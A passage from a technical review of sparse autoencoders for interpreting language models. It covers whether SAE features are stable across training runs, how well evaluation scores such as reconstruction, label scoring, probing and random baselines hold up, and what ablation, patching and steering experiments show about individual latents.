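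In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents change with the seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's dictionary direction had a match in the other runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but few latents were close to that figure. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

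The unstable latents mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. Automated labels mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable latents.

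Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are more than noise, because they span a similar subspace from run to run even though their individual directions change. Each SAE seems to divide the same subspace differently. On artificial data whose features were confined to a small subspace, SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. Curved features could have the same effect, because many different sets of directions can cover them equally well. In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so recovering the subspace only slightly narrows down where the features could lie.

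### Common features and growing dictionaries

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs differ, but argue that this is what one should expect if true features exist and the dictionary is too small to hold them all. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. For a dictionary with m latents, let T(m) be the combined frequency of all the features that are rarer than the m-th most common. Their recovery principle guarantees that an SAE learns feature i if

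pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. Features that were already covered stay covered.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word that means "without the sidewalk". If the two often occur apart, separate words are more efficient. The theorem therefore requires that, in any pair of features, each is sometimes active without the other. It also requires the right L0 and a loss close to the best possible.

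The theorem guarantees recovery of only a few features relative to the size of the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is about 1/m on the same scale, and with C = 1 the guarantee covers the √m most common features. That is 100 features for a dictionary of 10,000 (1%) and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million (0.1%). If frequencies fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/i^1.1, making the dictionary ten times larger increases the guaranteed number by only about 23%. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

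Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched. At most 15% of the principal components from the same collections matched, so similar data alone do not explain the overlap.

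| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Latents per SAE | Share of directions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Seed | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Seed | 131,072 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Seed | 16,384 | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues, two embedding models | Dictionary size | 4,096, against all larger sizes | 69% and 73% |
| Peng and colleagues, two embedding models | Training text | 16,384 | 26 to 59% |

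These figures conflict less than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 directions is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Thirty per cent of 131,072 is about 39,000. Both results are compatible with a set of common features that recur across training runs and many rarer ones that depend on the run. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all found that frequently active latents were more likely to have a match.

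Leask and colleagues expect SAEs to keep combining features as their dictionaries grow, while Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to separate the features again. In Peng and colleagues' account, a small SAE has one latent for a whole family, such as words that begin with "a". A medium-sized SAE has no latent for the whole family, but has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" that each include part of the "a" direction. A large SAE has room for "a" as well as the narrower features.

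They found this pattern in one of the embedding models. The best latent for "a" was active on 96% of "ab" words in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072. But the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 produces mixtures. It may also explain part of the disagreement, because Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, while Leask and colleagues' swaps towards larger SAEs lowered the average number of active latents.

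Raising k doesn't fully solve the problem, because Paulo and Belrose found that it made SAEs agree less. The theorem for hierarchies also assumes that a child feature can be stronger than its parent on some inputs, which prevents the child's latent from completely taking over the parent's share. If "short" and "begins with S" always have equal strength, as in the earlier example of absorption, this assumption fails and the theorem no longer rules out a complete takeover.

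A match between two SAEs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SAEs with the same training objective can make the same mistake. A mixture of features that lowers the loss in one run will probably lower it in the next. Agreement between different networks is harder to explain this way. Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for their two embedding models and found about 11,000 latents, or 8%, whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7 between the two models. These latents probably track something real in the text, although two models can both represent a property that neither uses. Peng and colleagues have so far tested only text embeddings, and they name the residual stream as a natural next target. Leask and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues worked on the residual stream of language models, and Paulo and Belrose mainly on MLP outputs.

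## What can be learned about a feature without intervening

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs and their latents mainly by indirect scores. Most of these scores are easy to compute because they need only text, saved activations and sometimes a second language model as a judge. Shi and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature on six levels, from its presence in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the bottom.

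### Reconstruction scores

Explained variance compares an SAE's reconstruction error with how much the activations vary:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x'|²) / (average of |x − mean activation|²)

Explained variance is 1 when the SAE reconstructs activations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always returning the mean activation. A high value shows that sums of a few dictionary directions approximate the activations well, but many different dictionaries can achieve this.

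Korznikov and colleagues tested how well explained variance indicates whether an SAE has found the true feature directions. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while TopK found 99.9%.

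When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all among the most common. In this data the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing the rest.

The test is demanding because, by the rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions, twice as many as these activations had. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data did determine the directions, and the other designs' explained variance did not reveal that they had missed them. The features were also independent, unlike those in language. On a different artificial dataset with related features, BatchTopK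 explained 80% of the variance at an L0 of 20, yet the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest dictionary direction was only 0.32.

A second score is the one for substituting reconstructions into the model, on which Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 reached 98.2%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

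If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2 and the loss with the activation set to zero is 12, the score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0) = 0.98. Measuring this score is already an intervention, but it replaces the whole activation at once. The score therefore shows that the dictionary as a whole preserves most of what the model needs for typical text, but not which latents matter.

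An average over typical text can also hide the loss of important information. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests. Probes trained on an SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

### Labels and their scores

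The passages on which a latent is most active suggest a label, but the label also implies whether the latent should be active on every other passage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, in which a latent with the automated label "mentions of living rooms" separated English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

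When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was not active at all on the French one. The latent therefore detects mainly an English phrase rather than the concept its label describes, and no number of further English examples would have revealed this.

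Other labels are wrong when first assigned. For example, a latent whose activations identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Scoring a label on new passages catches some of these mistakes, but the score depends on which passages the test includes. SAEBench uses 14 for each latent: two that activate it most strongly, two drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten random ones. A language model reads the label and predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share it gets right. If the ten random passages do not activate the latent, a model that always predicts "inactive" scores 10/14, or 71%, and a label that fits only the two strongest passages scores 12/14, or 86%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found an average score of 84% for a published Gemma Scope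 SAE.

Random passages are also easy to rule out. The "living rooms" label would probably pass, because a small random sample is very unlikely to include a French passage about living rooms. An overly broad label such as "homes and furniture" might pass too. Cunningham and colleagues also scored labels on random passages alone, which gives less weight to the strongest activations. They warn that this method probably underrates sparse latents, which are rarely active in such passages.

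Smith and colleagues raise a separate problem with averaging scores over latents. Suppose an SAE has 990 latents with clear labels, each active on 0.5% of tokens, and 10 without, each active on 50%. Then 99% of the latents have clear labels, but about five latents of each kind are active on an average token, so a researcher would understand only about half of the active latents. They therefore tried weighting each latent's score by how often the latent is active.

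A good label score shows that a description predicts when a latent is active on text like the test passages. It is not evidence about the latent's dictionary direction or its effect on the model, because the score is calculated without using either.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a named concept instead of a latent. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, picks the k latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. High accuracy with one latent shows that the latent carries information about the concept in these texts.

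A latent that predicts a concept may still track something that only accompanies the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space.

Searching a large dictionary also produces matches by chance. With 32,768 latents and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 1,600 would pass even if none had any connection to the concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another as the real latents but no connection to the concept beyond what the real latents carry. A latent counts as a discovery only if it helps a classifier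 more than its copy does, by a large enough margin. Among the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M, 129 passed for positive or negative sentiment, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%.

A latent can fail the test because another latent carries the same information, or because the test lacks the power to detect a weak connection. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations therefore does not follow. The guarantee also assumes that a normal distribution describes the latent values well, which is doubtful for values that are often exactly zero.

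### SAEs with random parts

If these scores show that an SAE has learned a network's features, an SAE that cannot learn them should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, by restricting what the SAE could learn in three ways:

- The frozen decoder has random dictionary directions that never change, so only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.
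- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows that never change. The SAE learns only the dictionary and the threshold at which each latent becomes active.

The best baseline came close to a fully trained SAE on each of three tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person without changing others. These figures come from different baselines, and none did this well on all three tests. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

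| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The gaps look small partly because the useful range of each score is small. Guessing gives 0.5 in probing, and Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.65 at the same layer using residual stream coordinates instead of latents. Causal editing averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly separate them from the baselines.

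Across all the models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on explained variance. It is therefore fairer to describe the baselines as nearly as good on some tests than as equally good.

Labels and probing depend on latent values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder learns freely in both frozen-decoder baselines. A latent can therefore learn to recognise a real pattern in the text even if its dictionary direction is arbitrary. Good scores from these baselines show that labels and probing are poor evidence about dictionary directions. They don't show that random detectors are easy to interpret. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7, on a balanced test where guessing gives 0.5.

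The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because training can turn each latent a long way towards a feature. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, while random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, but this rules out only a close match. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a direction at right angles, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

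Korznikov and colleagues present the study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs. It does not show that the latents of trained SAEs are meaningless. Korznikov's team recommends training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test. A design that clearly beat the baselines would provide better evidence than a high score alone.

### SAEs for random networks

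A different control randomises the language model, not the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and with the models before any training. As a further control, they ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding.

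They scored labels mainly by fuzzing, in which a judge sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to decide whether those tokens activate the latent. For the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained version, which fits the clear difference that Bricken and colleagues found with a one-layer network.

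The labels for a random network can be accurate because the same token always starts from the same embedding. The activations therefore carry information about which token it is, and an SAE can learn a latent for one word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models, it spread more widely in later layers, which would be expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

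High average label scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network *learned*. Heap and colleagues do not claim, however, that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in randomly initialized ones. A label such as "errors in code, in any programming language" would be harder to explain by token identity than "the word *house*". Their study also sampled only 100 latents per SAE.

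### Scores that disagree

SAEBench combines eight kinds of test, because improving one score can make another worse. Karvonen and colleagues used it to test more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption and probing. Larger dictionaries generally improved label scores and loss recovered, but absorption got worse in every design, if only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Measuring only reconstruction and labels would have missed this problem.

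Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, which tests SAEs on words with several meanings. A good SAE should respond differently to "bank" when it means the side of a river than when it means a lender. They found that SAE designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily separate meanings better.

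The tests vary in quality. Chanin repeated them on the same SAE with different random seeds, followed the scores during training, and compared the scores with the truth on artificial data. The two tests that did badly both ablate latents in the SAE's output and measure the effect on a separate classifier, not on the language model. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made an SAE worse. On one of these tests, spurious correlation removal, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of ten latents.

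Sparse probing did better, with scores that rose as dictionary directions became more similar to the true features. The rank correlations were roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for concepts the SAEs could be expected to cover. But with 16 latents, the test cannot distinguish good SAEs from better ones, because nearly every SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

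Chanin also estimated how large a difference between two single runs must be to exceed the noise. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035 with SAEBench's original five datasets and 0.004 with the 113 in a newer version. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.029 between the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder. That is below the original test's threshold for single runs, although they averaged over three. Their results partly reflect a test too noisy to detect small differences.

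### Comparisons with ordinary probes

An SAE could be useful without matching a network's features exactly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an SAE's latents make better inputs for a classifier than the raw activations do. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and included conditions where they expected SAEs to help: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong training labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. A classifier that sees only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

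In the main comparison, the researchers chose the best classifier for each task on held-out validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing this way avoids crediting SAEs with lucky test results. When data was plentiful and balanced, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered average performance. Including them didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or groups were unequal either. For wrong labels or unfamiliar texts, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and the SAE probe usually did worse.

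Their result conflicted with an earlier one from Anthropic, which found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. In that study, the SAE probe used each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, and the ordinary probe used the highest value of each residual stream coordinate, which is a poor summary of the residual stream. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole prompt, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks against ordinary probes that used only the last token. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt.

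Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, a task that matters for safety. The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, and the test data came from other datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

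An SAE may have the right features even if it performs worse than a probe. Smith and colleagues note that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many features. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even the true features might give a classifier only a small advantage. But both points weaken the practical case for using SAEs as detectors.

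Later SAE designs have not clearly done better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. In the 2026 tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, classifiers on a TopK SAE's latents were also about one percentage point less accurate than those on raw activations. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels accept that a future kind of SAE may do better and think it is reasonable to keep working on one.

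SAEs helped both teams find problems in their data. Smith and colleagues used latents to spot formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, which a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of those labels, and on these sentences the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. They later found that the ordinary probe could also have led them to the mislabelled sentences. But a probe needs a named property and labelled examples, whereas an SAE's latents can draw attention to a pattern that nobody had thought to look for.

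## Testing a feature by intervention

A latent can have an accurate label, predict a concept on new text and reappear in every training run without affecting what the model does next. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change its value while the model is running and compare the output with that of a normal run. They can change the value in several ways, which test different things.

### How to edit a latent

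Researchers usually edit latents in the same way as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. In symbols, where z stands for the latent values and x − x' is the reconstruction error before the edit:

x_new = decode(z edited) + (x − x')

Because of the last term, an edit that changes nothing returns the original activation exactly.

Suppose that only latent i changes, from zᵢ to α. The decoder takes a plain sum, so everything else cancels:

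x_new = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

If the latent's value zᵢ is 3, setting it to zero subtracts 3 times its dictionary direction, and raising it to 30 adds 27 times that direction. The encoder affects the result only through zᵢ. When a latent is inactive, setting it to zero changes nothing, and steering with it adds a fixed vector that the researcher could have found in some other way.

### What each test can establish

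Ablation sets a latent to zero or to its average to test necessity, meaning whether the model needs that latent to produce its normal output on these inputs. Zero is a natural choice because most latents are zero on most tokens. An attention head's output is rarely zero, so researchers often replace it with its average instead. A sufficiency test keeps a chosen group of latents and removes all the others. If the model still produces its normal output, the group supplies everything the model needs from that layer for the task.

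Ablating a latent doesn't show what it represents. If a model relies on a latent to keep its sentences grammatical, ablating that latent may also make the model's answers about history worse, but that wouldn't mean the latent represents history.

Steering sets a latent to a value the researcher chooses, often on text where the latent is normally inactive. A positive result shows that pushing the activation in the latent's direction *can* have a certain effect, but the model may ordinarily produce that effect by other means.

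Interchange, also called activation patching, copies values from a run on one input into a run on another. It tests what information the values carry. Suppose a model correctly answers 2 × (3 + 5) = 16 and 3 × (2 + 1) = 9, and a researcher thinks that a certain group of latents holds the sum inside the brackets. The researcher runs the model on the first problem, but replaces the values of those latents with the ones they have on the second. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

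| What the copied values hold | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The sum inside the brackets | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The number outside the brackets | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| The first number inside the brackets | 2 × (2 + 5) = 14 |
| The final answer | 9 |
| Nothing the model uses | 16 |

This makes interchange more informative than ablation, which would show only that the answer is no longer 16. But an answer of 6 doesn't show whether the model has already added the two numbers at that point, because copying both the 2 and the 1 would also give 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. Researchers also need many pairs of problems, because a single match could be a coincidence. The two problems in each pair have to be similar enough that each quantity in one has a counterpart in the other, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for ordinary conversation.

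### Deleting latents for single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that each stand for one word and its variants. Such latents are a good starting point because there is little doubt about their labels. They chose latents whose dictionary directions were much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. On 4,096 passages of web text, they removed each latent wherever it was active and measured how much its token's logit changed. As a control, they did the same with random latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

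They repeated this at nearly every layer of five models, two of which had two sets of SAEs, for 208 layer conditions in all. In 178 of them, removing the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did.

| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Latents whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
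| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

The last column shows how much information about the token remained at the ablated layer. Cho and colleagues converted the edited activation directly into logits and looked up the token's rank among all tokens. A token counted as keeping its rank if its rank number at most roughly doubled after the ablation. With the Llama Scope SAEs, tokens nearly always kept their rank, which suggests that other directions in the same activation carried much the same information.

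Cho and colleagues conclude that a latent's causal role depends on the family of SAEs it comes from. The contrast with Llama Scope is weak evidence for this, because they tested those SAEs only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built from it, so the language models could account for the difference. Gemma-3-1B provides better evidence, because two sets of SAEs for this one model gave 9 and 18 significant layers. For 627 tokens with a latent in both kinds of SAE for the same Gemma model, removing the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more. The activation function doesn't seem to be the cause, since a comparison of SAEs that differed only in activation function favoured JumpReLU over TopK. Differences in training data, dictionary size and training procedure could still explain the results.

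A significant effect can also be very small. Across all the models, removing a latent for a common noun changed the noun's logit by −0.063 on average, which lowers the odds of that token by about 6%. Only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. Latents for numbers had a much larger average effect of −0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%.

The choice of logit may explain part of this. A latent for "house" is usually active on the word itself, where the model is predicting the next word, so the logit of "house" measures how likely the model is to repeat it. The latent may mostly affect the logits of other words. The effect was also 13 to 30 times larger in the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers than in the first quarter, while removing early latents disturbed the layers after them more than removing late latents did. Measuring only the final logits would therefore understate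 how much the early latents matter.

Cho and colleagues chose the single-word latents by their similarity to a token's embedding, so part of the effect could have come from the latents' directions raising that token's logit. They therefore repeated some of the tests against other latents whose directions were equally similar to the embedding. The single-word latents still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases.

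### Latents that track structure without affecting the output

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found latents with clear meanings but no visible effect. They trained small two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose rules they knew, then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer. One language puts every operator before the expressions it applies to, so the model has to track how many expressions are still missing. One latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

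If the model used this latent as a counter, forcing it on should make the model stop after one more expression. The researchers set it to its largest absolute value, to the negative of that value, and to zero. For four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model produced exactly the number needed every time. In a simplified English grammar, another latent was active only on adjectives. Changing its value over the same range hardly altered the mix of parts of speech in the model's sentences or how many were grammatical.

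These models ran on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, so either other latents must have carried the number of missing expressions to the output, or the second layer must have recomputed it from the earlier tokens. The experiment shows that the model doesn't depend on this one latent, even though the latent's label is correct.

To encourage latents with real effects, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's loss. For each token, they found the token in the same sequence with the most similar latent values and mixed the two sets of values in some proportion, such as 70 to 30. The term penalizes any difference between the model's resulting logits and the same mixture of the two tokens' logits. After this training, raising an adjective latent made nouns more likely, as expected in a grammar where only a noun can follow an adjective. But raising it enough to have a clear effect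 also left far fewer sentences grammatical.

The extra term worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. In this grammar, the words that can follow these parts of speech are always the same, but the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object. Menon and colleagues explain that the term rewards latents with a nearly linear effect on the logits. Keeping count of missing expressions relies on attention, which is far from linear, so the new training didn't produce a working counter either.

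### A close match that never activates

In a small experiment, Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that ablation and steering can disagree about a single latent. Bal trained a toy model like the one introduced by Elhage and colleagues, which stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, and then an SAE with 128 latents. Every feature had a dictionary direction with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the closest-matching latents, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never activated on any of 500 inputs that contained only their feature.

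Both features belonged to antipodal pairs, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. In the earlier two-feature example, where h = x₁ − x₂, suppose the latent's direction is +1. When the second feature occurs alone with strength 0.5, h is −0.5 and the ReLU sets the latent to zero, so ablating the latent changes nothing. But forcing the latent to −0.5 on an input with neither feature makes h −0.5, and the network responds as if the second feature were present. In Bal's model, this kind of steering moved the intended feature more than 200 times as much as it moved the average other feature.

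The close match depends on ignoring the sign. With the sign included, the cosine similarity is about −1, and few people would say that the SAE had a latent for that feature. The steering also uses negative values, which the encoder can never produce. But researchers often ignore the sign when comparing directions, and checking whether a latent is active when its feature is present would catch the mistake. Bal also checked a public SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, by a looser standard, and one of the seven never activated on prompts about its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

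### Testing latents on a known circuit

Because there is no list of true features, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses a task that others had already studied in detail. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) traced the attention heads responsible. Some heads detect which name is repeated and its position. Others use this information to turn attention away from that name, and the name mover heads copy the other name to the output.

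For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from labelled examples. Its vector for "Mary is the recipient" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Other vectors represent the repeated name and the order of the names. Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average approximates its activation.

They tested whether a dictionary's reconstructions were sufficient by putting them in place of the real activations and checking how much of the model's preference for the right name survived. That preference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is about 3.3 on average. To test whether the reconstructions were necessary, they removed them and kept only the average activation plus the reconstruction error:

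necessity = 1 − |D(average + error) − D(average)| / |D(normal) − D(average)|

Here D is the model's average preference for the right name. Suppose D falls from 3.3 to 0.3 when the researchers use only the average activation, and to 0.9 when they add the error. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, because adding the error restores a fifth of the lost preference. SAEs with an L1 penalty did well on both tests when trained on sentences of this type, but poorly when trained on general web text.

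The next test was whether changing a few latents could change one fact and leave the rest alone. To replace the recipient's name, the researchers removed one latent and added another. They counted the edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a sentence containing the new name. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit removed, because an SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of two names and their order. Swapping one of those latents would replace the whole sentence's information instead of a single name.

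Gated and TopK SAEs came close to the labelled dictionary at this, while L1 SAEs were much worse. The gated and TopK SAEs did best when the researchers could use whichever latents brought the activation nearest to its target, and less well when they had to choose latents by how well their activity matched the name. A latent's label was a useful guide to its effect, but not the best one. The conditions also favoured these SAEs, because they were trained only on sentences of this type and the TopK SAE used exactly three latents per activation, the same number as the labelled dictionary.

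### The dispute over steering

The *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration led many researchers to expect that SAEs would be a good way to control models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with the alternatives. They took 500 labels of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and tried to make the model work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

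score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any scale makes the overall score zero. This rule penalizes answers that mention the concept constantly but ignore the question. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, with SAEs well behind. SAEs also did worse at detecting concepts than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The baselines that needed training used only 144 labelled examples per concept.

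A low steering score can mean that the latent has little effect, or that it has a strong effect its label doesn't describe. The labels in *AxBench* came from the texts that activate each latent, and a latent that detects something doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Menon and colleagues' adjective latent would have failed a test that looked for more adjectives, because it made the model produce nouns.

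Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of the poor result to the labels. For each of 11 Stack Exchange forums, they discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches between the remaining latents and the forum's tags. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. For several forums, the scores came close to those Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains small added matrices. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone.

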